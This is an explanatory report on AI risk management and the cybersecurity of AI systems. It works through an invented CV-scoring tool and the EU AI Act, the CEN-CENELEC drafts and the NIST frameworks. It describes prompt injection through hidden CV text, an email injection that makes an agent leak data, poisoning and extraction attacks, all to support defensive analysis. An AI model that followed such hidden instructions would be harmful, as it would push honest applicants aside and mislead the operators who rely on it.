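# AI Risk Management and the Cybersecurity of AI: Testing Correct Functioning, Testing Under Attack, and Choosing Precautions

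## What do AI risk management and the cybersecurity of AI each cover?

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could harm people, making that harm less likely or less severe, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The cybersecurity of AI means protecting an AI system from people who want to make it fail or to steal from it. Both are related to older fields. Safety engineers have long studied accidents in aircraft and nuclear plants, while security engineers have studied spies, thieves and hackers, and the two groups developed separate vocabularies and ways of testing.

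Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw the line at intent: safety deals with harm that nobody meant to cause, and security deals with attacks. Not everyone uses the words this way. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, for instance, counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter. Risk management is broader than safety in the narrow sense, because anyone who asks how a system could harm people has to ask about attackers too. Most of the cybersecurity of AI therefore falls inside it. (Most, because a thief who copies a model may hurt nobody except its owner.)

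### An example: scoring job applications

Suppose an employer receives 20,000 job applications a year and buys a tool from another company to score them. The tool is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The model scores each application by comparing it with the job description, and the employer's recruiters open only the applications with the highest scores.

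*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes the usual sequence. Software extracts the text of the CV and the job description, then converts both into lists of numbers it can compare. It scores the match and ranks the applicants into a shortlist. A language model can do several of these steps in one go. Human recruiters make the final decision.

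That last step offers limited reassurance, because in the example the recruiters decide only about the people the tool has let through. The tool rejects everyone else based on their score alone.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, which brings a long list of duties. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Most of them fall on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An employer that uses such a system is the deployer.

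Providers often build their tools on another company's model, and Punzi and colleagues concentrate on this case. The provider must still show that the whole tool meets the law, even though the model's maker has to share only fairly high-level information about the model. The maker may also update the model, which can shift scores even when the provider has changed nothing.

### The basic terms

The model is only one part of the tool. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" was unclear in many of them. It proposes that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and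 outputs. For risk management, it makes sense to include the surrounding data and people too, since harm can start with any of them.

The distinction matters for the recruitment tool because someone who tested the model alone would miss a gap in the software that extracts text from PDFs. That software sits outside the model and extracts white text on a white page as well as black text, so the model receives words that recruiters can't see.

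The remaining terms are easiest to take together. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, loss or unfair treatment that people suffer | A qualified applicant loses the chance of an interview |
| Hazard | A possible source of harm, whether or not anyone intends it | The model underrates CVs with an unusual layout |
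| Threat | A possible deliberate act against the system by someone with a goal | An applicant hides instructions to the model in a CV |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that a threat can exploit | The applicant's text and the employer's instructions reach the model in one stream |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How often the tool buries good applications, and how much that costs the applicants |
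| Precaution | Any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm | Recruiters also read a random sample of low-scoring applications |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after precautions are in place | Good applications outside the sample still go unread |

The definition of risk comes from the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The "probability" in that definition is hard to estimate when the source of harm is a person. A provider can estimate how often the model misjudges unusual layouts by testing it on a few thousand CVs. But how often applicants will try to cheat depends on what they know, what they stand to gain and whether they expect the employer to notice, all of which can change within a month.

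### How people attack AI systems

Security specialists usually sort attacks by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can get at information, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or the system's behaviour, and availability means that the system works when people need it. An outsider who downloads the applicants' CVs from the recruitment tool breaches its confidentiality. An applicant who manipulates a score damages its integrity, and someone who floods the tool with junk on the day of a deadline damages its availability.

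Much of the cybersecurity of AI is ordinary computer security. For example, an attacker can use a stolen password to get into an AI company's database, just as they could at any other company. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same point on its page *AI Research*, and adds that existing security guidance does not fully cover attacks on machine learning itself. Four types of these attacks come up repeatedly.

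An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, mentions altered images of stop signs that a model mistook for speed-limit signs.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from, or with data the system looks up later, to change its behaviour. Spam filters were an early target, and researchers had described poisoning attacks on them by 2008. These filters learn from incoming mail, so an attacker can influence what they learn by sending messages.

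Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it should process as a single text, with no reliable barrier between them. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model will process, such as a web page or a CV. In 2025 some academics used prompt injection to try to sway peer review, one of the few earlier real cases that *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) could cite. *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that recruitment is an unusually clear setting for the attack because the applicant controls the entire CV.

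A confidentiality attack extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of patients with one disease. An outsider who can query the model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was used in training, which alone would reveal the person's diagnosis.

In all four cases the AI system is the target. Criminals' use of AI as a tool, to write fraudulent emails or find flaws in other people's software, is a different subject. A NIST draft guide from December 2025 separates securing AI systems, which is the cybersecurity of AI, from defending with AI and from thwarting AI-enabled attacks.

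### Accidental failure and chosen failure

A provider cannot cover both accidents and attacks just by testing the tool thoroughly. Lin and colleagues explain why with an analogy from communications engineering. A sender computes a short number, called a checksum, from a message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. If noise on the line has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But a person who rewrites the message can attach a new checksum computed from the new text, and the check will pass. A more reliable checksum would not stop this person, so the sender and receiver need a code that depends on a secret key.

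An early experiment measured the same split in neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. It misread only 1.64% of the test images. They then used a computer to search for the smallest change to each image that would produce a wrong answer. Changes averaging 0.058 in brightness (root mean square over the pixels) made the network misread every image in the training set. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same images.

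So every image had a failure very close to it, but random changes almost never produced one. Szegedy and colleagues describe such inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called the changes "intentionally worst-case", which also describes what attackers do in general. The network was tiny by present standards, so its percentages can't be applied to a modern language model, but the difference between sampling and searching still matters. Vassilev and colleagues noted in 2025 that widely used machine-learning algorithms still lacked the kind of security proof that cryptographers can sometimes give.

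A little arithmetic shows what this means for the recruitment tool. If the tool fails on a share *p* of ordinary applications and receives *N* of them a year, the expected number of failures is *N* × *p*. Suppose some odd turn of phrase gives any CV a top score, and that it occurs by chance in one application out of 100,000. With 20,000 applications a year, the employer will see it about once in five years. Any sensible risk manager would leave it alone. Then an applicant discovers the phrase and posts it on a careers forum, and 200 people use it in the next year. The failure has become a thousand times more frequent, and the tool has not changed. (These figures are invented too.)

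Average performance is informative about accidents because accidents depend on the conditions of use, but only while those conditions hold. An average over all applicants can also hide poor results for one group of them. Average performance reveals very little about attacks, because an attacker needs only one input that works. The risk of attack depends on whether such an input exists and how much effort it takes to find.

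Security work also misses some problems. A tool could resist every hidden instruction, leak nothing, never go offline, and still give low scores to good applicants who write in their second language. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a medical system that is safe from data theft but harms patients through bias, and a self-driving car that behaves well in normal traffic but can be hacked remotely. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks. That is reasonable, but a provider who worked only from their catalogue would never look for the second-language problem.

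### Who is harmed when the recruitment tool fails

If the model scores an honest application too low, the applicant loses a chance at the job and will probably never learn why. The employer loses a good candidate without knowing it, because nobody opens the low-scoring applications. If these errors fall mainly on one group, they amount to discrimination. Punzi and colleagues list both discrimination and unfair exclusion among the risks of scoring. A score that is too high does less harm to the applicant, and a recruiter who opens the application may well spot the error, but the error still uses up a place that another applicant should have had.

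Now suppose an applicant hides instructions to the model in white text and gets a top score. The applicant gains, but if the shortlist has a fixed length, an honest applicant near the cut-off drops out, and the employer wastes an interview or makes a poor hire. The recruiters at least see the cheat's application, but not the one it pushed out.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often applicants try something like this. They ran an automatic detector over 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for text that the applicant seemed to have hidden on purpose. At that rate, the invented employer would receive about 200 such CVs a year. Over 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden skills, work experience or similar material, but no instructions to the model. Zhang and colleagues count both this material and hidden instructions as prompt injection, but a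 hidden list of skills is closer to padding. They found it in CVs from 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to fool keyword searches. Explicit instructions appeared in 4.3% of the flagged CVs in one of their two datasets and 9.5% in the other, so the employer would receive somewhere between 8 and 23 CVs with instructions a year.

The trend is less clear than the study's headlines suggest. In the longer-running dataset, the share of flagged CVs stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. These figures also do not show that the trick works. Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring decisions and chose not to test the attack on live systems, so the number of honest applicants who have lost a place this way is unknown.

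Their manual checks also identified a third group who could be harmed, applicants whose CVs were wrongly flagged. In about one flagged CV in seven, the detector had reacted to harmless decorative text in the background colour or to watermark fragments left by a file converter. If the invented employer automatically rejected every CV this detector flagged, it would turn away roughly 28 people a year who had not tried to cheat.

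## How do standards and laws join AI risk management and cybersecurity?

The AI Act sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked two standards bodies to write them: CEN, and CENELEC, which covers electrical and electronic technology. In May 2026 they circulated draft standards on AI risk management (prEN 18228) and the cybersecurity of AI systems (prEN 18282). The provider of the recruitment tool would need both, but they measure risk differently.

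### Two definitions of risk

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the AI Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The draft covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure when that damage can affect people in one of these ways. It excludes risks to organisations.

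The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), repeats that definition and adds one for "cybersecurity risk", the potential for loss or disruption from an incident affecting an AI system. The size of this risk depends on how large the loss would be and how probable the incident is. CEN-CENELEC adapted the wording from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A note to the definition, which draws on an older information security standard, connects this risk with harm to an organisation.

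Suppose three things go wrong at the invented employer. Ten applicants a year reach the shortlist by hiding instructions in their CVs. Each takes a place from an honest applicant and wastes an interview that costs the employer €200. Once every two years, someone floods the tool with junk and shuts it down for two days. This costs the employer and the provider €20,000, but the employer extends the deadline and every applicant still gets a score. Finally, the model underrates CVs with unusual layouts, so 60 good applicants a year lose an interview.

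| Event (all figures invented) | Applicants who lose an interview, per year | Loss to employer and provider from attacks, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants hide instructions in CVs | 10 | €2,000 |
| Junk traffic shuts the tool down | 0 | €10,000 |
| The model underrates unusual layouts | 60 | None, because nobody attacked the tool |

A security team and a risk manager can rank the same events differently without either making a mistake. A security team that ranks them by money will deal with the junk traffic first. A risk manager who ranks them by the number of applicants affected will start with the layouts, then turn to the hidden instructions, and may never get to the junk traffic.

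People can manage the conflict if they notice it. The introduction to the cybersecurity draft acknowledges that attacks can harm health, safety and fundamental rights, and a provider is free to estimate both kinds of severity. The danger is that someone copies a "low" severity rating from the security team's spreadsheet into the risk manager's. The probability may need adjusting too, because the security team estimates how often an incident happens, while the risk manager needs to know how often it harms someone.

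### One process in two drafts

According to its introduction, the cybersecurity draft supplies methods for finding AI-specific circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, which the provider can then consider in the overall risk management process. The draft does not create a separate risk management system. The table shows one attack at each of the steps.

| Step in the cybersecurity draft | In the recruitment tool (invented) | Where the result goes in the risk management draft |
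|---|---|---|
| Circumstances and assets | Anyone can upload a CV. The assets include the model, the scoring instructions and the stored CVs | Intended purpose and the system's risk-related characteristics |
| Vulnerabilities | The software extracts white text, and the model receives it along with the employer's instructions | Hazards and hazardous situations |
| Threats | An applicant who wants an interview hides instructions in a CV | Foreseeable misuse and risk scenarios |
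| Relevant risks | Hidden instructions raise some scores and push honest applicants off the shortlist | Risk estimation and risk evaluation |
| Measures | The software discards text that a recruiter could not see | Risk control and residual risk |
| Tests | Testers submit CVs with hidden text and count how many gain a place | Test plan and test reports |
| Documentation | The provider records the attack, the fix and the results | Risk management file |

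The cybersecurity draft has a heading for only one of these links. That heading covers both "risk acceptance" and the link to the AI system's risk control measures. The other links come from matching the two tables of contents.

In the first step, both teams need the same description of the tool. If the security team thinks the tool only advises recruiters, but the risk manager knows that nobody opens the low-scoring applications, they will judge a manipulated score very differently. The cybersecurity draft separates short-term "circumstances" from the long-term "environment". For the recruitment tool, a deadline with thousands of applications would be a circumstance, and the employer's computer network would be part of the environment.

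The draft covers vulnerabilities before threats, and each has a section that links it to the other and to the measures. Separating them is useful because different people can exploit the same vulnerability for different purposes. An applicant can exploit the single stream of text to raise a score, and a competitor of the provider could exploit it to extract the hidden scoring instructions. Only the applicant's attack deprives anyone of an interview, so the two will look quite different to the risk manager.

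The risk management draft covers attackers mainly under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. A note in the draft adds that misuse can be intentional. Zhang and colleagues flagged about 1% of real CVs for deliberately hidden text, so a provider would find it hard to argue that hiding text in CVs is unforeseeable.

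The cybersecurity draft divides measures against each main type of attack into five parts: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For hidden text in a CV, the provider might prevent the attack by discarding invisible words and detect attempts by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page. It might respond by sending suspicious CVs to a recruiter and resolve the matter by rescoring everyone in that hiring round. In most standards a control can be any precaution, but in this draft "control" means limiting the consequences of an attack over time, for example by having recruiters read a random sample of low-scoring applications.

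The draft applies the five parts to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components used in training, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but covers threats to generative AI under a single heading without the five-part division. That is a little awkward for the recruitment tool, since its users are most likely to attempt prompt injection.

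Risk managers also have to report their results back to the security team. Rejecting flagged CVs automatically would look like a success to that team, because fewer attacks would get through. But it would also turn away roughly 28 honest applicants a year, and people would notice this harm only if they treated the security measure itself as a hazard.

The testing part of the cybersecurity draft has headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red teaming. It also has headings for assumptions about what the attacker knows, acceptance criteria, and "life cycle triggers", which are presumably events such as a model update that call for new tests. The test results would go into the risk management file, a term that CEN-CENELEC borrowed from the standard for medical devices. Some of the security information also belongs in the instructions for use,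 so that the employer learns what the tool can't withstand.

This process does not cover ordinary computer security. The cybersecurity draft leaves the underlying computers, software and networks to existing standards, so even if a provider followed both drafts, someone with a stolen password could still take the stored CVs.

### What Articles 9 and 15 require

Two articles of the AI Act underlie the two drafts. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text of the first, which describes a cycle that continues as long as the system exists. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimates and evaluates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It also evaluates further risks revealed by data from actual use, and adopts measures against the risks. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the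 system overall.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider of the recruitment tool can correct how the tool scores unusual layouts and warn employers not to rely on the score alone. The provider isn't responsible under this article if an employer receives the warning and still hires unfairly, although other laws may apply to the employer.

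The Act links risk management to cybersecurity through testing. Article 9 requires tests to ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including those in Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, though it never mentions attackers. Before testing, providers must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A company that already runs a risk management process under another EU law may combine it with the one Article 9 requires.

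*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the main parts of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 then separates accidents from attacks, as does the list of the Act's duties in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024).

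Article 15(4) requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. For a recruitment tool, Punzi and colleagues suggest asking whether a failure or change in a supplier's model could lead to wrong scores. A provider could answer with records of which model version it used, a fallback for outages, and monitoring for odd patterns in the scores.

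Article 15(5) deals with outsiders who try to exploit the system's vulnerabilities, and the cybersecurity draft takes its types of attack from this paragraph. The draft's introduction describes the attackers as "unauthorized third parties". That presumably includes a cheating applicant, who has permission to send in a CV but not to rewrite the employer's instructions.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly separates red teaming from stress testing, monitoring for changes in the data and deliberately causing breakdowns, which it lists under resilience and reliability. But some precautions serve both paragraphs of Article 15. For example, software that discards invisible text removes both watermark fragments from a file converter, which are an error under Article 15(4), and white text from a cheating applicant, which is an attack under Article 15(5).

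### When the rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU's product safety laws, such as medical devices. The two main reasons the regulation gives are that standards were late and that the national authorities and assessment arrangements were late too. It did not amend Article 9 or Article 15.

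Many tools will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years. If a supplier replaces the tool's language model, the provider and a regulator might well disagree about whether the design has changed significantly.

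To help providers that depend on another company's model, the same regulation requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Either can face a fine for neglecting this. Without such an agreement, the provider has little information about the model, because the detailed documentation of a general-purpose model goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, as Punzi and colleagues explain.

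A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its essential security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The European Union wrote this rule into the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, and Article 9 still applies, so the provider must still consider how an attack could hurt applicants.

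The standards are unfinished. In May 2023, CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request to write them by 30 April 2025 (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Vagueness*). The two drafts reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies can comment, more than a year after that deadline. Each carries a warning that it is not yet a European standard and may change.

Providers are waiting for these standards because of the legal effect they would have. If the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes harmonised, and authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Following a draft does not create this presumption. The two standards also would not cover all of Article 15, because CEN and CENELEC are addressing accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229, outside its first part, which covers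 logging, transparency and human oversight.

### Frameworks outside the AI Act

The main framework in the United States is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers the system's context and possible harms, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers decisions about what to do. The framework lists security as one of the qualities of trustworthy AI, alongside reliability, safety and fairness.

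NIST avoided the European conflict over definitions by counting harm to people, organisations and wider systems such as the environment. A provider following NIST's framework would fill in both columns of the table of invented events. The provider would still have to decide how to weigh ten lost interviews against €10,000, because NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerable level of risk.

Two other NIST projects focus on security. The draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, NIST IR 8596, applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its readers typically already run a security programme and want to know what AI changes.

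The other project, COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems), is more detailed. It builds on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. An "overlay" adapts the catalogue to one kind of technology. For example, the catalogue already contains a control on checking inputs, and an overlay could explain what that means for a CV that a language model will process. NIST started the project in 2025, and its plans that year included overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

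In 2023, before the AI Act became law, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorted good practice into three layers, starting with ordinary computer security, then security specific to AI, then advice for particular sectors. The framework is now mostly of historical interest, but its layers still help show what prEN 18282 covers. The draft belongs to the middle layer. It refers providers elsewhere for ordinary computer security, and it is written for high-risk systems in general, not for a particular sector.

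ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has finished its own standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles are arranged by life-cycle stage, from design to retirement. It assigns duties to developers, to the organisations that operate a system and to those that look after its data. A provider who needs guidance now may find it more useful than an unfinished draft. But it does not provide a method for judging harm to applicants, and CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, are writing the harmonised standards for Articles 9 and 15.

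The international standard ISO/IEC 27090:2026 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. CEN-CENELEC adapted the definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282 from an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so the European and international texts share at least some vocabulary. ISO's older guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on a general standard that defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. That definition suits a company protecting its business, but if an honest applicant loses an interview, that might not affect the company's objectives.

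### Are the legal terms too vague to test against?

None of these documents specifies a score that the provider's recruitment tool must reach to pass. Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions for recruitment systems. To answer one of the questions, the provider has to say what number would be an "appropriate" level of robustness.

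Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 sets general aims without metrics or acceptable limits. According to the Act itself, benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking. They think "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

Two studies used similar neural networks to look for disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a kidney cancer network against six types of attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a network to recognise signs of tuberculosis in X-rays from Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how well the network separated sick from healthy patients before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays. Robustness to attacks would be almost no evidence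 of robustness to images from a new place, and vice versa.

The recruitment tool has the same problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new CV layout shifts scores by an average of two points out of 100. Most applicants are too far from the cut-off for this to matter, but if many are within two points of it, the shift could replace a good part of the bottom of the shortlist. A provider who tested only the average change in score would then pass the tool, even though it would fail a test of the shortlist.

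Accuracy is no easier to define. Measuring it requires a correct answer to compare with, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many tasks have none. They discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance. Scoring job applications seems similar, since two experienced recruiters can disagree about the same CV. A provider could measure how often its system agrees with recruiters' past decisions, but would then be treating the recruiters' prejudices as correct answers.

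The Act does not define consistency, which Article 15 also requires. Drawing on work by Henrik Nolte and colleagues, Gardhouse and colleagues note that people usually assess it by tracking how much accuracy or robustness varies over time. Any weakness in those measures therefore also affects the assessment of consistency. For example, a tool that is unfair to the same applicants every month would count as consistent.

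Tamponi and colleagues argue that thresholds have to depend on context, and don't want one number for the whole EU. In their view, a filter that protects children from harmful videos should block some harmless ones too, and more false alarms may be acceptable in a system for spotting shoplifters if it misses fewer thieves. Article 9 likewise requires providers to set thresholds that suit the system's purpose. The risk management draft also leaves the levels open, requiring only that the criteria for acceptable risk be objective.

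This is a good argument against a universal pass mark, but it doesn't show who should choose the threshold for a particular use. A provider who must set the threshold before testing can't lower it after a bad result, but can still choose an easy one at the start. Recruitment tools have no outside assessor who could object, because among the uses in Annex III, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment only of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces.

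The probability of an attack depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, so a probabilistic threshold for attacks is meaningful only if it comes with a description of the attacker.

Tamponi and colleagues propose adding field-specific standards beneath the general ones to narrow the provider's discretion. Each would list the changes that systems in that field should withstand, with suitable tests. Because benchmarks can become obsolete within months, a shared repository would hold current methods and let providers suggest new ones. This would be a lot of work for standards bodies, which have already missed their deadline for the general standards. For recruitment, they could probably agree on a list of changes to test, such as different layouts, second-language phrasing and hidden text, much sooner than on a pass mark for each.

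## How does a developer find out what can go wrong, by accident or by attack?

A provider can use hazard analysis and threat modelling to find out what might go wrong. In hazard analysis, the analysts start with the system's purpose and foreseeable misuse, then ask how someone could come to harm. In threat modelling, they start with the things worth attacking, called assets, and the people who might attack them. The resulting threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do.

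A developer who searched in only one direction would miss a lot. A hazard analyst might never think of a competitor buying the recruitment tool to copy it, and a threat modeller could easily overlook the low scores for unusual layouts, which occur without an attacker.

A provider can search for accidents and attacks separately and combine the lists, but the same event may appear under two names. For example, it may be "extracted text differs from the visible page" on one list and "prompt injection through a CV" on the other, and each team may assume that the other is dealing with it. Joint methods reduce this risk by having everyone start from the same loss.

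### Working back from a loss

One joint method is STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson's *STPA Handbook* introduces STPA as a hazard analysis technique that considers not only failures of single components but also accidents that happen when every part does its job and the parts combine badly. In the recruitment tool, the model can rank applications as designed and the recruiters can read from the top as instructed, yet they can still miss a good applicant.

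The analysts first agree on the losses they cannot accept, such as a qualified applicant missing an interview for reasons unrelated to the job. They then describe the states that could lead to each loss, for instance a strong application ranked below the point where recruiters stop reading. Next they draw a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. For the recruitment tool, the diagram would show that recruiters learn nothing about the applications they never open, so they judge the tool only by the applicants it favoured.

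The analysts use the diagram to list the ways in which an action could be unsafe. STPA has four: a needed action doesn't happen, a harmful action happens, an action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or an action stops too soon or goes on too long. The analysts then look for causes, and STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. The examples in the table are invented.

| Unsafe action by the tool | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
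|---|---|---|
| It leaves a qualified applicant off the shortlist | The model underrates an unusual layout | Someone has tampered with the data the model learned from |
| It puts a weak applicant on the shortlist | Invisible fragments from a file converter look like skills | The applicant has hidden instructions in the CV |
| It ranks applicants before all the applications are in | The deadline is in the wrong time zone | Junk traffic delays the last applications |
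| It stops reading a CV too soon | The software gives up at a large image | Someone has flooded the tool with files that use up its processing time |

Attackers come late in this analysis for two reasons. A provider knows its own tool far better than it knows strangers' intentions, and one change to the tool, such as discarding invisible text, can sometimes deal with both the accidental and the deliberate cause of a problem.

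But STPA does little to help the team think of deliberate causes, so the team needs someone who knows how attackers work. The method also depends heavily on the list of harms the analysts write at the start. If they list only harms to applicants, they will probably never consider theft of the model.

### Attack trees

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) also works back from losses and adds a way of scoring the results. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. A hypothetical software developer runs a booking service alone and lets the agent handle customers' emails.

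The analysts list the assets, such as the customer database, and rate the damage to the business if each lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each serious loss becomes the top of an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into smaller steps. For customer data to leak, an attacker has to redirect the agent with instructions in an email, and the agent has to send the data out. Under each of these steps, the analysts list the ways it could happen in this system.

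They rate the likelihood of each path as low, moderate or high, depending on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and how well existing precautions block the path. Each objective gets the rating of its most likely path, because an attacker can choose the easiest one. The attack succeeds only if the attacker achieves every objective, so its overall likelihood *L* is the lowest of the objectives' ratings: *L* = minᵢ(maxⱼ *l*ᵢⱼ), where *l*ᵢⱼ is the likelihood of path *j* to objective *i*. They then multiply *L* by impact to get a risk score of up to 9.

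The leak scored 9. Cutting the agent's command-running environment off from the network left the score at 9, because the agent could still send data out in an email or chat message. Restricting who could receive emails and removing links from the agent's replies lowered the score to 3. The hostile email would still reach the agent, because its job is to process customers' emails. Similarly, a recruitment tool has to process applicants' CVs, so a hostile CV would still reach it.

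The same trees can also cover accidents. For example, the agent could corrupt customers' booking records by making a mistake in a database command. Here the chance of the mistake replaces the attacker's skill. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowered the risk score from 6 to 3.

The scoring rule can substantially underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has five independent paths to a goal, each with a 30% chance of success. An attacker who tries them all succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, but the rule gives 30%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate such cases, and they recommend also looking at all the feasible paths together. If an attack instead needs three independent steps that each work half the time, it succeeds 12.5% of the time, but the rule gives 50%.

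A provider of a recruitment tool would also have to change what the method measures, because the method rates damage to the business and not to applicants.

### Classifying attacks

Analysts can only put an attack in a tree if they know about it, so they need a catalogue of known attacks. Vassilev and colleagues provide one, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens.

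An attacker may aim to breach a system's availability, integrity or confidentiality. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

The life-cycle stages are training and deployment. With generative AI, different organisations often carry out the two stages, so the provider of the recruitment tool may have to worry about training data it has never seen.

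For predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, they list six attacker capabilities. An attacker may be able to change the training data, the model, the inputs or the source code, or to send queries and see the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which attackers can tamper with training examples but cannot choose their labels, such as "suitable" or "unsuitable". For generative AI, attackers may also control a resource that the model consults, such as a document or web page.

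An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from "white-box" (everything) to "black-box" (little or nothing about its inner workings), with "gray-box" in between. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but a provider can assume it to test the worst case. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) and found that researchers often assume attackers have information they seldom have in practice.

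Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack that works on the substitute, and use it on the real model.

Here is how the scheme applies to four invented attacks on the recruitment tool:

| Attack | Goal | Stage | Capability | Knowledge |
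|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV | Breach integrity | Deployment | Controls a document the model reads | Black-box |
| A former employee alters hiring decisions that the model will learn from | Breach integrity | Training | Changes training data | Gray-box |
| A competitor buys the tool and copies its scoring | Breach confidentiality | Deployment | Sends queries and sees scores | Black-box |
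| Someone submits files that take very long to process | Breach availability | Deployment | Sends queries | Black-box |

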